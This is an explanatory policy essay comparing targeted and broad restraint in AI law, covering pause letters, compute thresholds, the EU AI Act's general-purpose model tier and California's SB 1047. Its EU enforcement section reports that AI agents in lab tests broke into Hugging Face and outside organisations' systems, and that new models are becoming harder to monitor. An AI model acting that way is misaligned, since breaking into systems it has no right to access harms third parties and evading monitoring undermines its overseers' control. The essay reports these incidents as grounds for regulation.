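# How the EU AI Act and US frontier AI bills chose targeted over broad restraint

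## Broad restraint, targeted restraint and what a law can aim at

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day, which a small number of companies build at great expense. A government that fears what these systems could do can slow the whole field, for instance by forbidding anyone to train a system above a given size. This approach is called broad restraint. Under targeted restraint, the government instead attaches duties to certain uses, models, companies or harms and leaves the rest of AI alone. Between 2024 and 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York all chose targeted restraint. Calls for broad restraint grew louder over the same period, and by September 2026 the biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

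### Calls for a general halt

The demand for a halt reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI labs to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop by themselves.

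In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that the pause would cover little, since other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The proposal was still a broad restraint, because it would have stopped everyone at the frontier, whatever they were building and however carefully they worked. The labs carried on anyway, and Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into training AI models, lists 14 later models with higher estimates than GPT-4's.

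In the institute's next big letter, on 22 October 2025, more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outsmarts human beings, as AFP reported in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Steve Bannon. The ban had no time limit. The signatories wanted it to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. The letter later passed 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The 2023 letter had used an existing model as its threshold, but nobody had yet built a superintelligence, so an official enforcing the ban would have to predict, before a training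 run, whether the result would count as one.

The latest call for a full halt dates from 29 September 2026. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts signed it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group that signed, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories want governments everywhere to stop the development, financing and sale of frontier AI immediately, and investors to withhold their money in the meantime. They would lift the moratorium only if five conditions were met. Independent assessors would have to certify advanced models before release, companies would have to disclose their safety spending and failed tests, and executives would have to face criminal liability for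 harm. Governments would have to ban capabilities that nobody can reliably control and set strict limits on AI in critical sectors such as health. Most of these conditions are targeted regulation, and the halt is meant to ensure that the regulation comes first.

All these demands rest on the argument that AI systems gain abilities faster than people learn to control them. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Models would then help build better models, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and their capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. A slowdown would leave more time for slower work. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, mentions better security around biological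 laboratories and better alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

Some of the reasons for a halt have little to do with losing control of AI. The 2025 signatories also feared mass unemployment and a loss of freedom and dignity, as The Nation (Thailand) reported in *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The groups behind the 2026 moratorium call pointed to existing harms, including mass fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs. These are weaker grounds for halting frontier development, because older and smaller models can do much of this damage and would stay in use, at least under a pause like the one proposed in 2023.

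Not everyone accepts the premise. Scientific American quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa on Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI. He did not "really see the cause for concern" and expected AI to keep progressing, possibly faster.

### Enforcement, and what a short pause would buy

Even people who would like the option of a slowdown doubt that anyone could enforce one today. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government only to support an international effort to develop those tools. An expert consulted by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA for *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms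 treaties of the Cold War.

A single legislature cannot enact a global halt, which matters for the choice between broad and targeted restraint. California can regulate companies that do business there, but it cannot stop a training run in Shenzhen. The prospects for a treaty were also poor. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed that individual governments use their power to deny market access to companies that fail basic safety requirements. Exclusion from a large market is a serious threat, but a condition of sale is much closer to ordinary product regulation than to a moratorium.

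Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, argued in *Time* in 2023 that a six-month pause was not nearly enough and that the world should shut down AI development entirely. Mati, a less prominent writer, supported building the capacity to pause in *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments*, but thought that a six-month stop by a few individual labs would probably have done harm. It might have, because the labs most willing to stop are presumably the more careful ones, and the others would use the time to catch up. A pause that bound every lab would avoid this problem. But the 2023 letter left labs free to do research and buy chips, so after six months they could have made up much of the delay with better methods and more hardware.

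A short delay can still be useful if a developer has specific work to do during it. Constantin reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027. The company planned to use the delay of at least six weeks to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a lab that stopped alone for six months could lose its entire lead.

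Amodei's position does not fit neatly into either camp. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. The four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace the same day, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But in a November essay, quoted by Lotz in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), he called an actual halt "infeasible and undesirable". He reasons that people would lose the benefits, above all in medicine, or that authoritarian states would build the technology instead. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, since his company had sold shares to the public less than two weeks before the November essay. However, the point about rival states does not depend on who makes it, and supporters of a national pause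 have no good reply to it.

The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also gives the main argument for targeted restraint, which is that risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. For example, whether someone can misuse a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. If Amodei is right, a law can reduce the danger by changing how companies build and release AI, without stopping them. If the danger comes mainly from the capabilities themselves, and safeguards do not hold, the argument fails and the advocates of a halt have the better case.

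### Four possible targets

A targeted law has to specify what it regulates. It can regulate a use, for example by forbidding employers to let an AI system decide by itself whom to dismiss. The underlying model can still be used to translate letters or write software. This approach works well when the danger comes from the setting in which a model is used, but badly when a model could help a terrorist design a pathogen, because the terrorist will not register that use with a regulator.

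A law can aim at a model, for example by requiring anyone who trains a model above a certain size to let an outside laboratory test it before release. The duty applies whatever customers later do with the model. But legislators must define which models they mean, ideally in a way that lets a developer check whether a model is covered before paying to train it.

A law can aim at a developer, for example by requiring every AI company with more than 5,000 employees to appoint a safety officer who reports to the board. An official can check a company's size from its accounts. The rule exempts universities and start-ups, but it also exempts a small firm with a dangerous model.

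A law can also aim at a harm, for example by requiring a company to pay for the damage if its AI system helps someone poison a city's water supply. Harm is the target closest to what people fear, and aiming at it leaves engineers free to choose their own precautions. But on its own, such a law applies only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people. Legislators who care about harms of that size therefore tend to want to require precautions as well.

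A statute can combine several of these, for instance by applying only to large companies, only to their largest models, and only to a short list of disasters. The boundary between targeted and broad restraint is also not always sharp. Aguirre wants governments to halt recursive self-improvement. Formally, this restricts a single line of research, but if most frontier progress came to depend on it, the effect would be a general slowdown.

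### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly identified the most powerful models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount above which a law's duties begin. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the US bills use 10^26, which is ten times as high.

For language models there is a simple estimate:

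training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, typically a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the computer first runs the model forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more, so the formula uses a factor of six. The formula leaves out some smaller sets of operations, but it is accurate enough to show whether most models are above or below a threshold.

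Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient historical example. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI arrives at the same figure, which puts the model well above 10^25 and well below 10^26. A model of the same size would have crossed the lower threshold after about 4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through Meta's training run, and would have needed some 41 trillion to reach the higher one.

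Training compute serves as a stand-in for dangerous abilities. Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens, and so work out in advance whether a law will apply. A test for dangerous abilities needs a finished model and some agreement about what to measure. Compute is also a single number, which leaves less to dispute in court, and it is somewhat related to ability. Epoch AI finds the correlation between compute and benchmark scores strong enough to estimate one from the other when a company keeps its figures secret.

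These outside estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch AI tried the method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model whose true figure is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator who wants to be sure will need the developer's own records.

The same difficulty affects any count of the models above a threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25, but considers its estimates high-precision for only nine of them. It could not confidently rule out another 22. The list contains nothing newer than mid-2025, so the present number is surely higher. Only two models on it have estimates above 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 is clearly above that threshold, at 4.6 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative, and its range starts below 10^26. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3, have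 no estimate.

Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The exact figures may be off, but the number will almost certainly rise. A fixed threshold that covers one or two companies when legislators write it will cover many more within a few years, unless someone has the power to raise it.

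Capable models can also fall below the threshold. Training methods improve, so the same ability takes less compute each year. If the compute needed halved annually, a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B would take 1.9 × 10^25 operations after one year and 0.95 × 10^25 after two, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Distillation has a similar effect. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model gains a good part of the large one's skill, but the formula includes only the small training run. Some models also gain ability by working through a problem at length before they answer, and training compute doesn't include that work. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less than 10^25 operations.

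Small specialised models are the hardest case for a compute threshold. Epoch AI found no biology, audio or game-playing systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, although it included three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3. A threshold at that level would thus cover these video generators but miss a model that predicts which mutations help a virus to spread. A legislator worried about that risk needs a rule about uses or harms, or a separate and much lower threshold for biological models.

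## The EU AI Act: rules for uses, then a tier for the largest models

When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, most commercial AI systems did a single job, and the proposal regulated them according to their use. The law the EU adopted in 2024 also regulates the largest models directly, however they are used. Legislators added that part late, after ChatGPT's success and the pause letter, and over the objections of France, Germany and Italy.

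### Four tiers of use

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers according to their use. Uses in the top tier are prohibited. For example, an employer may not use software that reads workers' emotions from their webcams, except for medical or safety reasons. A program that ranks job applicants is in the high-risk tier. Its provider, the company that puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, keep records and make sure that a person can overrule it. A shop's customer-service chatbot is in the transparency tier, so customers must be told that they are talking to a machine. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, this tier also requires clear labels for deepfakes and machine-readable marks in other AI-generated content. A spam filter is in the lowest tier, which imposes no duties.

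The 2021 proposal already had this structure, and the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the later political deal, describes that estimate as an answer to critics who feared overregulation of a young market.

The scheme depends on each system having a purpose that its provider can state. Suppose a recruitment firm builds its ranking program on a large language model. The firm must show that the training data was suitable, but has never seen it. The laboratory that built the model has the data, but the model also writes poems and corrects software, so the laboratory has no high-risk purpose to declare. Under the 2021 proposal, the laboratory only had to cooperate with the firm. Some dangers, such as a model helping someone plan a cyberattack, are also not tied to any use on the list.

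The member states, negotiating through the Council, first tried to extend the use tiers to general-purpose systems. A 2021 draft under the Slovenian presidency left these systems out, and a French draft brought them back in. The Council's agreed position of December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's launch, applied some of the high-risk requirements to them. But a provider could easily have avoided those requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service.

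### From the pause letter to the December deal

The European Parliament was still working on its position when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. Twelve members leading that work replied in April 2023 with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR. They shared some of the letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist".

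The twelve legislators accepted that the Act had a gap. They described it as a tool for specific high-risk uses and promised additional rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", then the usual term for broadly trained models that other companies adapt. They also asked the presidents of the Commission and the United States to call a world summit, and invited other countries to "exercise restraint and responsibility". They had received a prominent request for broad restraint and agreed that the subject was urgent, but they chose targeted restraint, and nothing in their plan would have stopped a training run.

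The position Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 would have required every developer of a foundation model to identify and reduce the dangers it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law, and to involve independent experts in that work. Developers of generative models would also have had to prevent illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in their training data. The position had no compute threshold, so a start-up with a small model would have had the same basic duties as OpenAI.

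In the autumn, negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission moved towards a tiered version proposed by Spain, which held the Council presidency. It would place light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier duties on the most capable ones. The negotiators considered compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP and settled on 10^25. With a threshold of 10^26, the upper tier would have had no confirmed member until Grok-3 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

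In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly undid the plan with a joint paper that rejected binding duties for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. The deal of 8 December 2023 kept the tiers. It imposed documentation and copyright duties on all providers of general-purpose models, and safety duties only on those whose models carry systemic risk. It also gave the three governments a concession by letting providers use a code of practice to show that they comply.

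### Should a law regulate the technology?

The three governments argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". In their view, a model is a component that creates risk when somebody puts it to use, and the use tiers already apply at that point. Governor Gavin Newsom of California expressed a similar preference when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, then Europe's best-known developers of large models, lobbied against the model rules, and their governments also did not want to burden them while they tried to catch up with American companies.

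Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), replied with an economic argument. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, Hacker (2023) called developers of foundation models the "least-cost avoider", the law and economics term for the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. If a model writes working malware on request and a thousand companies build products on it, rules for applications alone would leave each company to install its own filter, though the developer could fix the fault once for all of them.

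This argument is a good one when the fault is in the model, but many faults are not. If an employer adjusts a ranking program using its own biased past hiring decisions, the model's developer cannot see the problem, let alone fix it easily. So it justifies adding rules for models to the rules for uses, but not replacing the rules for uses.

Hacker cited an estimate by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, that compliance would cost roughly 1% of total development costs for models of about 10^24 FLOP, the class of the original ChatGPT. That is €500,000 for a model that cost €50 million to develop. The Future Society supports regulation, and the share is presumably higher for small developers, since the cost of tests and paperwork doesn't shrink in proportion to the model. Still, the estimate would have to be many times too low before compliance deterred anyone able to pay for such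 a model.

Hacker considered the final deal too weak. As far as he knew, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others exceeded its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He wanted to lower the threshold to 10^24 and require every foundation model to undergo red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He also recommended a ban on the open release of models trained with 10^23 FLOP or more, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, but the Act contains no such ban.

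The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for the pause, also lobbied for binding rules on general-purpose models. Digital-rights groups such as European Digital Rights focused more on the use tiers, seeking full bans on live facial recognition in public places and on emotion recognition. They won partial bans. Police may still use live facial recognition in cases the Act lists, and the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools.

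### Which models the tier covers

A general-purpose AI model, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 3(63), is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform many distinct tasks and can go into many other products. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. "Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the Commission uses a rule of thumb. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. A model with 7 billion parameters would be just below that line after 2 trillion training tokens:

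6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

It would cross the line after about 2.4 trillion. Providers of models above the line must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers are exempt from the documentation duty unless their model has systemic risk.

Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives two routes into the systemic-risk tier. A model enters if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what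 the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the data, benchmark results and the number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

The second route, designation by the Commission, partly offsets the weaknesses of compute thresholds. If a developer distils a large model into a small one that is nearly as good, the Commission can still designate the small one. But each designation takes staff, evidence and a decision, whereas the presumption applies automatically to any model above the threshold.

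Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when they no longer reflect the state of the art. It does this by a delegated act, a type of rule that Parliament and the Council can block. The Commission's guidance lists the 10^25 threshold as under review, and the consolidated text of July 2026 still has it. Hacker wanted a lower threshold, to cover more models that he thought dangerous. But training runs are growing, and unless the threshold rises, a tier meant for the most advanced models will fill up with ordinary ones. A higher threshold seems better if the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can promptly designate dangerous smaller models for the tier. If it can't, raising the threshold would release those models from their safety duties.

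Under Article 52, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. A company that has planned a run of 3 × 10^25 operations may therefore have to give notice before the model exists. With the notice, it can argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This might work for a video generator that needed a lot of compute but can't write code or discuss chemistry. If the provider fails to prove its case, the Commission rejects the arguments under Article 52(3) and the model stays in the tier. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can later ask for a reassessment, but it needs new reasons.

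The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that affects the EU market on a large scale, through the model's reach or harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* questions the word "specific", because small models also produce disinformation and biased answers. If only risks unique to the most advanced models count, those harms might fall outside the tier however widely they spread.

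### Duties, recalls and fines

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk have four main duties:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks.
- They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These rules don't require a company to get permission before training or releasing a model, and a company that complies with them can use as much training compute as it likes.

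The Commission's strongest powers apply when something goes wrong. It may demand documents and access to a model for evaluation. Under Article 93, it may then "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request.

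The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover risks a €300 million fine, which it could probably afford. Losing access to the EU market would hurt it much more, so the recall power is likely to be the main deterrent.

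A separate implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules cover access to models, the choice of independent experts and a provider's right to answer preliminary findings. The Commission can investigate or request measures without first opening formal proceedings.

### The 2026 amendments

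Most high-risk rules were originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, which took effect on 27 July. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment, education and credit now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as machinery and toys, move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators' reason was that delays to technical standards and national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

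They also narrowed the high-risk tier a little. A component now counts as a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so AI that just makes a machine more convenient to use no longer qualifies.

However, the prohibited tier grew. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. But the legislators wrote that it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images.

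The postponement did not affect the model tier, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out while the amendments were still being negotiated. The model rules are in force even though the three governments opposed them. The high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, do not yet apply, although the same governments had no objection in principle to regulating uses.

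### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

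By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. This happened over the summer, while both companies were running tests. It is evidence against the claim that risk comes only from applications, because no customer had put these models to use.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that when AI executives called for a slower pace that month, another spokesperson answered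 that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. The twelve members of Parliament had given much the same answer in 2023, before the rules existed.

It is uncertain whether this tier's duties apply to a model during testing. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes research and development before release, and Article 2 more broadly excludes testing before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market. The Commission says the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. The notification rule supports the Commission to some extent, because it can apply before a model is finished. The Commission's reading is weakest for a model that a company never intends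 to sell. If the duties begin only when a model reaches the market, a laboratory could use a very dangerous model internally for months with no duties under this tier, and internal use is where recursive self-improvement would happen.

The AI Office has nonetheless sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after finding the documents they provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

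Safety groups now mostly ask the EU to use the law it has. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, The Future Society and two other organisations called for the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU itself to check the training compute and test results that providers report, since the strictest duties depend on what companies declare. The request is sensible, but meeting it takes staff. Pour Demain, another signatory, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

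By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission fines either company on that basis, the EU's courts will probably have to decide how far the research exclusion goes.

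## California's SB 1047: a duty of care for the most expensive models

California's legislature targeted models rather than uses. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent those models from causing a catastrophe or helping someone else cause one. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was its author. The Assembly passed the final text on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it the next day, by 29 votes to 9 according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

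### Which models and which harms

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million, as the developer reasonably estimated from average cloud prices when training began. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data, became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

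The price test matters more as computing gets cheaper. Suppose cloud providers charge $1 for 10^18 operations. A run of 10^26 operations then costs $100 million. If the price halves, the same run costs $50 million, and a developer can use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before any duties begin. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. Opponents called this "nonsensical" in the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), since one company would stay under the law in perpetuity while a competitor that trained a similar model six months later might escape it. They had a point, because a fall in the price of training does not make a model's abilities less dangerous.

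"Critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The same thresholds applied to harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

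The definition excluded three kinds of harm. The first was harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, illustrated the "ordinary person" wording in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* with a bioweapon made by expert synthesis of obscure virology papers, which would still count. The second was harm from other software combined with a covered model, if the model did not materially contribute. The third was harm that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. For example, the developer would not have been responsible for a cyberattack if the hacker had used the model only to polish the English of a ransom note.

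### Duties from training to release

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It had to be able to shut down the training run, the model and every copy under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its precautions and tests, when it would shut the model down, and how it would deal with the risk that someone modified the model later. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer had to publish a redacted version, and the state's Attorney General could ask for the rest.

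The next set of duties applied before a developer released a covered model or used it for anything beyond training or evaluating that model or complying with the law. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable. A laboratory that used a covered model to develop its successor would therefore have had to test the covered model first, even if no customer ever saw it. EU law is uncertain on this kind of internal use.

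Once a model was in use, the bill required its developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2026, and publish a redacted report. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer had 72 hours to report any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

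The Attorney General could have sought civil penalties from a developer only if a violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model trained with $200 million of compute. Damages could have been far higher. Developers would have written their own safety protocols, but a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. A developer whose protocol was much weaker than the others would therefore have taken a legal risk.

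### The ban on releasing a dangerous model

Section 22603(c) prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it beyond training and evaluation, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Suppose a company's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that users can easily get around the safeguards. The company could not release the model until it had improved the safeguards, tested again and reduced the remaining risk to a reasonable level. A competitor with a safer model could release it in the meantime.

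This is a conditional stop on one model. The 2023 pause letter would have stopped every frontier laboratory, whatever its tests showed. SB 1047 also required no permit. The developer made the first judgement, and the Attorney General could challenge it in court. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and no ban on AI above a compute threshold.

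The ban could have approached a general halt if nobody had been able to make a frontier model reasonably safe. Laboratories could still have trained and tested new models, but they could not have deployed them. Advocates of a pause think one is needed in roughly this situation.

### What changed during 2024

The March 2024 version came closer to restraining training itself. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer first had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in the planned model. If not, it had to put safeguards in place, and to refrain from training if an unreasonable risk remained. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. The committee replied that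 developers could still train without a positive determination, and expected most to do so. The final text contains neither the determination nor the duty to refrain from training.

| Subject | March 2024 version | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, under a nine-member board |
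| False certification | Perjury | No new criminal liability |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year from 2026 |
| Prices | Uniform public price lists for models and computing | No rule |

Many of the later changes followed requests from Anthropic (2024). In July the company offered its support if legislators abolished the Frontier Model Division, removed the perjury provisions and the pricing rules, and mostly confined enforcement to dishonesty, missing protocols and imminent or actual catastrophes. It also suggested a floor for fine-tuning of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. In August Wiener accepted the first three requests, set the floor at $10 million and limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a weaker and more familiar standard. But the Attorney General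 could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred. Anthropic did not get the 15 days it wanted for reporting incidents, or the removal of the customer checks and the catch-all category of harm.

Some changes made the bill stricter. The Future of Life Institute had asked for independent audits, and the Assembly committee made them compulsory in June. Under the committee's version, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model from 2028 onwards, which is close to a licence issued by a private firm. The final text required audits earlier, from 2026, but dropped the certificate.

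### Developers or wrongdoers?

Many opponents thought the bill regulated the wrong thing. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight business and policy groups objected that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Eight Democratic members of Congress from California argued that developers cannot fully control how customers use their models, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) noted that bioweapons and large cyberattacks were already illegal, and wanted the law to punish bad conduct.

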